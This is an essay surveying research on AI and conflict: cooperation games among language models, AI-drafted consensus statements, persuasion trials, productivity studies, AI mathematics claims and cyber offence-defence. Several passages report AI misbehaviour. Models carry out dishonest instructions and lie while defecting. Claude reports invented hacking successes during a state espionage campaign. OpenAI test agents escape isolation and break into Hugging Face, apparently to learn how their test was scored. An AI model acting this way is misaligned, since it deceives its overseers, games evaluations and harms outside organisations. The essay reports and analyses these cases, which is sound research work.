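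This is compatible with Li and Shirado's result. Better reasoning helps a model find the choice that serves its own interest, which is restraint in the fishery and free-riding in a public goods game played once. But good reasoning is evidently not enough by itself, since *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which capable models failed to coordinate even when doing so required no sacrifice.

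### Rules that make cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules of their four dilemmas. In one version, the same players met repeatedly. In another, they changed partners but could see each new partner's record. A third let players hand their move to a mediator, a program with a published plan such as "cooperate if everyone has delegated to me, otherwise defect". The last version allowed binding contracts. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a contract could make a defector give the other player 3 points, so that defecting against a cooperator would earn 2 points instead of 5.

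The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0% means the payoff if everyone defects and 100% the payoff if everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers calculated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned the most.

| Added rule | Mixed group of models | After users switch to the most successful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
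| Partner's record visible | 32% | Not calculated |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Competition between models reduced cooperation when there were no such rules but made it almost universal when there were. This is among the more hopeful results in the field because achieving cooperation this way doesn't require building an unselfish AI.

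Cooperation does require the rules. Rival great powers have nobody to enforce contracts between them and no mediator they all trust. They do interact repeatedly, and in the experiments repetition produced a good deal of cooperation even before any switching. Reputation worked surprisingly badly. Models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record, and a more detailed record lowered the result from 32% to 23%.

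In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), groups of models cooperated more on average when they could communicate, especially in public. Average cooperation rose from 59% without communication to 92% when the models could speak publicly, and Grok's rose from under 5% to 95%. When they could only send private messages, the average was 70%, and Gemini's cooperation fell from 56% without communication to 32%. Qwen cooperated only 62% of the time even with every channel open, and it sometimes lied while defecting.

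*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that models with the power to fine others tended to fine those who had contributed most. The study included very small models, so frontier models may do better. But giving AI systems the power to punish won't necessarily make them enforce the norm a negotiator intends.

### Drafting a statement people can share

Other experiments study agreement among people. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that writes statements for groups who disagree about social or political issues. The researchers named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who based his theory of democracy on free and equal discussion.

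Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* describes the procedure. Each member first writes down an opinion. The model drafts several statements meant to reflect the whole group, and the members rank them and criticise the winner. The model writes revised versions, and the members rank these to choose a final text.

The experiments had 5,734 participants, who preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' views often moved closer together afterwards. The same team obtained consistent results in a citizens' assembly it organised, a more realistic setting but not an independent replication.

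However, people can prefer the same text without settling their dispute. Tessler and colleagues trained the model to maximise the group's approval, and a statement can win approval by leaving out the point that divides people. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* examines the values built into the tool, including assumptions about what counts as good deliberation and what role participants should have. A statement that most residents like may be useful to a town that wants to know what they agree on, but it doesn't resolve a conflict over where to put a waste incinerator, because someone will still have to live next to it.

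### Cheating through a machine

AI may also weaken the honesty that agreements depend on. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people instruct machines to do tasks in which cheating earned more money.

Köbis and colleagues found that people asked a machine for more cheating when they didn't have to spell it out, and could instead give it examples to learn from or set it a general goal. For example, a manager who tells an assistant to maximise profit hasn't told anyone to falsify the accounts, and can think of himself as honest. In the experiments, the effect appeared both when people chose to delegate and when they had to.

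The second finding is that machines were far more likely than human agents to carry out plainly and fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions that named the task reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. Fraud and oppression have always needed accomplices, some of whom refuse or talk to the police. An employer who can replace them with software loses that check.

Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites an experiment with a collective-risk game, in which a group must raise enough money to avoid a shared loss. People who let artificial agents decide their contributions succeeded more often than people who made each decision themselves. This may be because people who have to set a plan in advance can't withdraw in a moment of annoyance with the others.

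### Who wins an argument

Persuasion adds to productive capacity when it settles a quarrel and to conflict capacity when it inflames one. Both take much the same skill, whether someone is talking two neighbours out of a lawsuit or into one.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their support for a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed the proposal by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated their support again. They were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

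| Human persuaders | Number | Increase in support compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at each point in their earlier conversations. The coaching reduced AI's lead, measured within each experiment, from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the debaters' own results improved too little to distinguish from chance.

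The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly their speed and reply length. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds. The limits also cut the checkable factual claims it made from about 37 per conversation to 12. Since speed, length and number of claims all changed together, the experiment can't show which mattered most. But across the different groups of persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted how much people changed their minds.

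The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor. Participants who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. An advantage that comes from the quantity of claims helps a dishonest advocate as much as an honest one, unless the people who build and run the system make it keep to the truth.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective, a ratio based on the increases, not the total amounts given. The difference of about 15 pence is more reliable than the ratio, which is imprecise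 because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy discussions, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and there was no detectable effect on a new decision to donate. An effect of about two points could still decide a close referendum. Nobody has yet tested the effect of a year of regular conversations.

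If both sides of a campaign use equally persuasive AI, some of the gains should cancel out, as they did for the two companies with AI legal assistants. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could then pass to AI developers, because they decide which positions their models argue for. Cheap persuasion might also help a small charity compete with a rich lobby. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues measured how well AI persuades, but not who will be able to afford it or reach an audience with it.

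### Loyal agents, inherited quarrels

Developers try to make AI do what its user wants. Hammond and colleagues argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that this isn't enough to prevent conflict between AI systems, because users want incompatible things. If two users are in a dispute, agents that serve them faithfully will continue it.

The experiments give this argument some support. The models in Tewolde's games defected when told to look after their own points, and the machines in Köbis's study followed dishonest orders that people refused more often. Making these systems more obedient would not make either result less likely.

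Loyal agents could also carry on a conflict faster than their users can follow it. Ten messages take about 16 minutes at the debaters' pace, but two AI systems could exchange them in seconds. Two traders' agents might go from a disputed invoice to cancelled contracts before either trader had read the first message. The same speed would let the agents try hundreds of compromises in an afternoon, which is useful if the traders want to compromise. Requiring human approval for threats but not for offers would keep more of this benefit than slowing down every message.

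### From fellow citizens to hostile states

Of these findings, the one that repeated interaction encourages cooperation probably applies best to states, because neighbours usually expect to deal with each other for decades. But a government in Delaney's scenario expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage, so there may be no later rounds in which it could benefit from cooperating. That gives it the same reason to defect as there was in Gemini's matches when they were 75% likely to end.

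The Habermas Machine's results are harder to apply to bargaining between governments. Its users had little to gain by lying about their opinions, unlike the governments in Fearon's model, and a well-drafted treaty doesn't remove the commitment problem. AI drafting could help most where two governments already want an agreement but can't settle on the wording.

Hackenburg's participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about issues on which they were free to change their minds. A diplomat has instructions from his government and can't abandon them after a fifteen-minute conversation, however many facts he hears. The citizens of a rival country are much more like the participants. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with members of the public. A government could use such conversations to calm another country's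 voters or to turn them against one another. The latter may be easier because it doesn't need the other government's agreement, while a settlement needs both governments to sign and keep their word.

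## Measured gains in work and science

Researchers have compared people who work with AI to people who work without it to find out how much AI raises productivity, the A in the contest model. Many of these studies look at programmers, because computers record nearly everything programmers produce.

### Trials that assigned AI by chance

When access to AI is assigned at random, the people who get it should otherwise resemble those who don't, so a large difference in results probably comes from the AI. In 2023 Sida Peng and colleagues asked 95 professional programmers to write a simple web server, and gave about half of them GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types. Those with Copilot took 56% less time than the rest. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites other randomised trials with gains as small as 21%.

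Becker and colleagues found the opposite in a more realistic trial in 2025. They recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly allowed or barred AI on each of 246 tasks in projects the developers knew well. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%, so people's impressions are poor evidence of productivity. A public-sector study cited by He and colleagues found no significant change.

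These results may all be right. A programmer building something small from scratch can use most of what the AI suggests, while a developer who has maintained a large program for years often already knows what to write and has to check whether the AI's version fits the rest. The developers in Becker's study also used the tools of early 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) still describes the evidence on AI agents, which can carry out whole tasks, as limited and mixed, with both Becker's slowdown and gains of 35–40%.

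Demirer and colleagues note that most studies of other office work, such as law, writing and customer support, find gains of 15–50%. Most of these studies tested early chatbots, and the results depend on the task. Demirer and colleagues cite one study in which people did worse with AI on tasks beyond its abilities.

### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before they merge it.

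He and colleagues followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The announcement itself hardly changed output. Developers' pull requests rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept rising with practice, and the company reached its target in the tenth month. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. The added changes were also larger than before, so the developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

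This is weaker evidence than a trial because the developers chose when to start using AI. Early adopters were already much more productive than their colleagues, so He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier record. After adjusting for whatever affected the whole company in a given month, they estimate that AI raised output to about 1.5 times its previous level. Even so, some developers may have taken up AI just as a busy project began. He and colleagues also cite a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers, who produced about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most, but a busy week could increase both AI use and pull requests.

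He and colleagues regard the company's gain as closer to an upper bound than to an average, because the company encouraged experiments and put no limit on AI use. Even there, the gain was barely visible in older programs.

With more code to review, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Automated reviewers soon covered more of them than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The company didn't have to undo or fix a larger share of changes afterwards, which is reassuring, but a security flaw can go unnoticed for years before an intruder finds it.

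### From code to finished products

Demirer and colleagues examined what happens to the extra code by studying more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share their work. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for developers who adopted every type of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended.

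| What developers produced | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Gains are smaller on measures that are closer to something a customer can use. Lines of code are a poor measure of value, since a good programmer often improves a program by deleting code.

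Demirer and colleagues also counted new programs in four online marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. A growing share don't attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may be worse, or people may need time to discover them, and it isn't possible to tell which from the data. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, where the benefits could be larger.

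Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a weak-link model. Each stage of production combines what the previous stage delivered with human work that AI hasn't speeded up, and neither is a good substitute for the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that one can't replace the other at all. If both inputs have equal weight, a simple version of the model is:

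Y = (½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

Here Y is a stage's output, X is the input from the previous stage and H is human effort. All three equal 1 before AI, and the exponents follow from the elasticity of 0.25. If AI doubles the amount of code and the reviewers' effort stays the same, the output of reviewed code rises by 21%. With ten times as much code it rises by 26%, and no amount of code can raise it further. If the reviewed code then goes to the same number of testers as before, that 26% gain leads to only a 10% gain in tested code.

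AI can ease such a limit by taking over the later stage too, as it began to do with code review at the company that He and colleagues studied. This raises output, but fewer people then understand what they are releasing.

### From products to the economy

In the survey for McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% reported any effect on their organisation's operating profit. The survey collected 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Survey answers are weaker evidence than records of what people did. The previous year's edition (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025) put the operating profit figure at 39%, but in a survey of this size, a fall of two percentage points could easily be chance.

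Profit is an imperfect measure of productive capacity, though. If every accountancy firm learns to prepare a tax return in half the time, competition may push fees down until profits return to their earlier level, and clients get the benefit. A firm can also profit from AI by taking customers from a rival or winning a lawsuit against it, without producing anything more. The survey can't be used to distinguish these cases.

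Changes across a whole profession look smaller than changes among adopters. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to more than 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. They estimate that AI writes 29% of functions (self-contained blocks of code) in the programming language Python in the United States, and that this has raised quarterly output by 3.6%. That increase is far below the 180% gain in commits that Demirer and colleagues found, probably partly because the larger figure applies only to people who adopted every generation of tool.

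Any gain shrinks further when measured across the whole economy. If AI cuts the cost of certain tasks by 30%, and those tasks make up 10% of all costs, the economy saves about 3%. Under the contest model's break-even rule, a rise in decisiveness from 1 to just 1.06 would cancel a 3% gain in productivity. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a tool that transforms one job may at first do little to offset a more dangerous world.

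### Mathematical proofs and who checked them

AI's contribution to science could matter more than its effect on office work, because a discovery can raise productivity for everyone who uses it. Its most striking results so far are in mathematics, where they are also easiest to check. A computer can verify every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. People still have to check that the code proves what its author claims and that the result is new.

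A claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, has had some of the most thorough checks. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he had produced the proof with the company's model Claude. His colleagues then used Claude to shorten it from 17 million lines of code to about 76,000. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran the shorter version through several checking programs and found no errors. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also got favourable results. Rubinstein has begun writing an account of the ideas for human readers, which had reached 265 pages in November and still had gaps.

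OpenAI has released many more results with less checking. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts cover 372 groups of results and that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service.

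About 42% of the main results in the 722 mathematics manuscripts OpenAI released came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company revised 14 more.

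OpenAI says its own audit caught the error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae credits outside experts. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but expects some of those without Lean proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Referees can take months to check one paper, and nobody yet knows how many of the 372 results will hold up under review.

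A computer-checked proof in Lean can be valid and still leave doubt about what it proves. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have smooth solutions. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen still thinks the code contains a real solution, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two different proofs.

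A similar dispute surrounds OpenAI's claim to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, has a rigorous foundation. Five physicists whom the company had invited to examine the proof released the Lean code in November, along with an assessment. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, argues that the official problem statement rules out this weaker kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties. If so, the announcement may be misleading even if the code has no errors.

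Lean also can't check whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, but the model had only found existing solutions (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). Finding forgotten papers is useful, but it is different from solving an open problem.

### When others can use a discovery

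A correct proof may not help people much if nobody understands it. One of the October manuscripts claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. It has a Lean proof, but the day after the release Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs so far. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture has already removed technical obstacles in the mathematician Dongryul Kim's work, even though he doesn't know whether anyone understands it.

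In December outside researchers, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, noticed that a proof published by OpenAI also settles a harder problem about the limits of computation, one the company's model had not been asked about. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу* reports this, citing New Scientist.

Practical benefits may take longer still. In late October OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption that certain logic puzzles take exponentially longer to solve as they grow. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* notes that the new method could still be far too slow to use. Two of the scientists who proposed the hypothesis are checking the result but have stressed that this doesn't mean they certify it.

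AI companies could make their results easier to understand. Axiom, a start-up that builds an AI mathematician, pairs each Lean proof with one that people can read. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that journals have accepted some of Axiom's work.

A computer program cannot quickly confirm a result in medicine or biology, because cells have to grow, patients have to join trials, and side effects may take years to appear. Testing is the weak link, so many good ideas will speed up cures only as far as laboratories and hospitals can test them. Progress in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how soon the cures that Amodei hopes for will arrive.

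The AI's contribution can also be hard to separate from that of the people who worked with it. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the model relied on those findings, some of the credit belongs to the group. In a similar dispute over Navier–Stokes, Infobae reports that two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which the company denied.

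### Why a small share of misuse can matter

Organisations mostly use AI for ordinary work. In McKinsey's survey, 12% of respondents said they were using AI agents on a large scale in information technology, 11% in managing knowledge and 10% in software engineering, compared with 3% in manufacturing. But these categories don't show the purpose of the work, since an agent that searches company records might help to design a pump or to plan a lawsuit.

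AI developers can count the requests that their filters classify as harmful, but the count is hard to interpret. Filters miss well-disguised requests. They may also be unable to classify an honest request, since a program's owner and an intruder can use the same words to ask for a search for its flaws.

A count of requests also ignores how much damage each one does. Suppose the average request brings $1 of benefit, and one in a million helps someone do harm they couldn't otherwise have done. The harm outweighs the benefit if those rare requests cause more than $1 million of damage on average, even if most of them cause none. If 999 out of 1,000 lead to nothing and the other helps cause a $2 billion disaster, the average is $2 million. A developer that blocked only those 999 could report that it had stopped 99.9% of misuse without having prevented any of the damage.

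Weak links hold back harmful projects as well as useful ones. Someone trying to build a weapon may need materials, equipment and practical skill, which better advice from a chatbot doesn't supply. A fraudster who sends false invoices faces fewer obstacles. The danger AI adds therefore depends on how many steps of a harmful plan still need something AI can't provide.

### Who has gained so far

Which workers gain most from AI varies by job. He and colleagues cite studies in which the least experienced workers gained most in writing and customer support, while in programming the gains went mostly to experienced people, who can judge whether the AI's code is good. At the company they studied, junior and senior developers gained about equally. Demirer and colleagues found larger proportional gains among less active developers on GitHub.

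Some people lose from the same increase in output. Demirer and colleagues cite research on a stock-image marketplace, where a large increase in new images crowded out established sellers. They also cite a study of books on Amazon, where new releases tripled between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell. Readers benefit from a few more good books, but these are harder to find because there are many more bad ones to search through.

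McKinsey found that the share of respondents who reported AI-related staff cuts over the past year was about half the share who had predicted them. Differences between countries in AI use may be narrowing, at least in programming, where Daniotti and colleagues describe the American lead as modest and shrinking.

Researchers increasingly depend on AI companies for access to models and results. The model behind the 722 manuscripts was still unavailable to the public in late November, so outside mathematicians could study its answers but couldn't ask it their own questions. 72news.ru reports that Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, fears that the companies' growing influence will increase inequality among scientists. According to SMARTmania, an independent panel of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on such releases has also warned AI companies against choosing in advance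 who sees new results. A company that keeps its best model to itself can use it for months before anyone else, to cure diseases or to gain power over its rivals.

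## Attack and defence in computer security and biology

A company with a better AI model than anyone else could use it to repair the world's software or to break into it. The same choice arises in biology, where research on how a virus works can help people make a vaccine or a weapon. Whether AI adds more to protection or to harm in these fields depends largely on how it changes the difficulty of attacking relative to defending.

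### What the offence-defence balance measures

Military writers usually express the offence-defence balance as a ratio. If an invader has to spend $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that a fixed ratio hides an assumption, because $6 million may not be just enough to beat $2 million. They let the ratio change with the amount that both sides spend. They also leave out the advantage of striking first, which Jervis counted as part of the balance. (This is Ben Garfinkel, not the Michelle Garfinkel who models conflict with Skaperdas.)

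In computer security, the offence-defence balance can also refer to spending, damage, the power to coerce, or inconvenience, according to Lohn (2025) in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*. Strong attackers inconvenience someone who has to remember thirty passwords, even if none of them ever attacks him. The balance is also hard to measure in money, because published estimates of the cost of an offensive operation differ by a factor of a million.

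*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* argues that deaths in war, which show no clear long-run trend, don't measure the balance between attack and defence. In the First World War, for example, machine guns and barbed wire made defence easier, and millions of soldiers died in failed attacks.

### When both sides search harder

In the contest models, making both sides twice as effective at fighting changed nothing, because the two gains cancelled. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the gains do not always cancel when the number of places to attack is limited.

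When two opposing armies grow equally, the growth can help the attacker at first and the defender later. Suppose a border has ten crossings, each wide enough for one division, and the attacker loses two soldiers for every defender he meets. If each side has one division, the defender has to spread his over all ten crossings because he doesn't know where the attack will come. The attacker sends his whole division to one crossing, and 80% of it gets through. If each side has two divisions, 1.2 divisions get through. If each has five, the defender has half a division at every crossing and no attackers get through.

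Their model of software works in a similar way. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker looks hard enough to find A of them and the defender looks hard enough to find D. If the two search independently, the number of flaws that only the attacker knows about is, on average:

E(S) = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share that the defender has missed. Security specialists call flaws that only the attacker has found zero days, because the defender has had no days to repair them. The table shows the results for a program with 100 flaws when both sides search equally hard. The last column adds a case that Garfinkel and Dafoe leave out, where the defender repairs only half the flaws he finds before an attack.

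| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use if the defender repairs all he finds | Flaws the attacker can use if the defender repairs half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

If a program has 100 flaws, an attacker can exploit only those the defender has missed. When AI raises the number each side finds from 10 to 50, the attacker gains, even though the defender has the same tool. When each side finds all 100, the attacker has nothing left to exploit. In an article for War on the Rocks, Garfinkel and Dafoe predict that defenders will eventually find every flaw that can be found.

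Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, argued in 2005 that looking for flaws does defenders little good, because an attacker is unlikely to have found the same ones. In the model, he is right when both sides find few flaws. If each finds one of 100 flaws, the chance that they find the same one is only 1%. His argument becomes weaker as each side finds a larger share of the flaws.

AI tools may also find the same flaws as each other more often than human experts do. A defender could then run the same tool as an attacker first and fix whatever it found. One sign of such overlap among defenders is a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that, according to the security company VulnCheck, another firm had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. But overlap only helps defenders who fix the flaws they find, because an attacker using a similar tool will find any that are left open.

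### Slow repairs and single flaws

The last column of the table shows how much the defender depends on repairing the flaws he finds. If he repairs less than half of them, more searching by both sides never helps him. The danger is greater still if he can repair only 10 flaws however many he finds, because an attacker who finds all 100 can then use 90. The defender can do better by repairing the most dangerous flaws first, but only if he knows which ones they are.

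Some flaws can't be repaired. A hospital may own a scanner whose manufacturer has gone out of business, and a water company may be unable to switch off its pumps to update them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) stresses that the hopeful part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's result assumes that organisations invest in defence. If they spend nothing, an attacker gains an advantage from even a small investment.

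The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. In a study by Demirer and colleagues, programmers wrote far more code with AI, and new code brings new flaws. Defenders therefore have to find flaws faster than their own colleagues create them.

Another problem is that an attacker may need only one flaw. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) to explain why attackers of critical infrastructure have an advantage. Suppose each side finds 99 flaws out of 100 and the defender repairs all those he finds. The average number of usable flaws has fallen from a peak of 25 to about 1, but the attacker has a 99% chance of knowing the one that remains, so he still almost certainly has a way in.

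One flaw doesn't usually give an intruder everything he wants, though. Lohn's survey of the literature lists nine arguments for each side, including that attackers need only one success and that they have to get through every layer of defence. These can both be true. If a company has three independent layers and each fails 20% of the time, an attack on it succeeds less than 1% of the time. But a criminal who tries the same attack on 100 such companies has a 55% chance of getting into at least one. A spy who wants one particular company's files is therefore much less likely to succeed than a thief who will take anyone's money.

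### Simulated attacks and real ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested how well AI models can attack computer networks. One of its tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model completed 16.

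In May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Chance could explain this difference, but the later version of Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI also gives models shorter tasks and records how long the same tasks take an expert. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of the tasks that models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend by so much that AISI's tasks were hardly long enough to measure their abilities.

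The simulations leave out most of what protects a real company. The models started with access to the network, nobody tried to stop them, and they faced no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five, but on a real network the first failure might alert the defenders. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside.

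Attackers have also used AI in real operations. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign by a group it linked to the Chinese state. The group had used Claude against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions. Claude's reports sometimes included successes that hadn't happened, so the group still needed to check its work. The campaign shows that AI can do much of a hacking team's work, though Anthropic is describing the misuse of its own product and outsiders can't easily check the percentages.

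In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills in an environment that should have been isolated. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, apparently to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI later paused some of its training. AISI says that agents in one of its own routine tests also took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

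Reasoning about attack and defence usually assumes that attackers weigh effort and risk against gains. The people responsible for these tests gained nothing from the attacks and would have prevented them if they could. The threat of punishment can make developers more careful, but it can't deter an attack they don't know about.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave early access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair that software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the first results. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure,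 found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Companies using a weaker, publicly available Claude model patched over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks.

AISI also used AI to look for weaknesses in its own research platform. It reports that every model it tried found something worth fixing, so organisations don't need the best model to benefit.

Repairs have been slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself searches this software for flaws and reports them to the maintainers. The May figures in the table come from Project Glasswing's update and a copy of Anthropic's dashboard that Openwall (2026) posted. The November figures come from Anthropic's later dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

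| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Found by Claude, mostly not yet checked | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Over those months maintainers patched roughly three flaws a day and received 21 new reports a day. At that pace they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic stopped reporting new flaws. The real backlog is probably somewhat smaller, because maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it and some reports are mistaken.

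In May Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. That average probably leaves out flaws not yet patched, which would make it too low. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. A patch also protects people only once they install it, and an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw.

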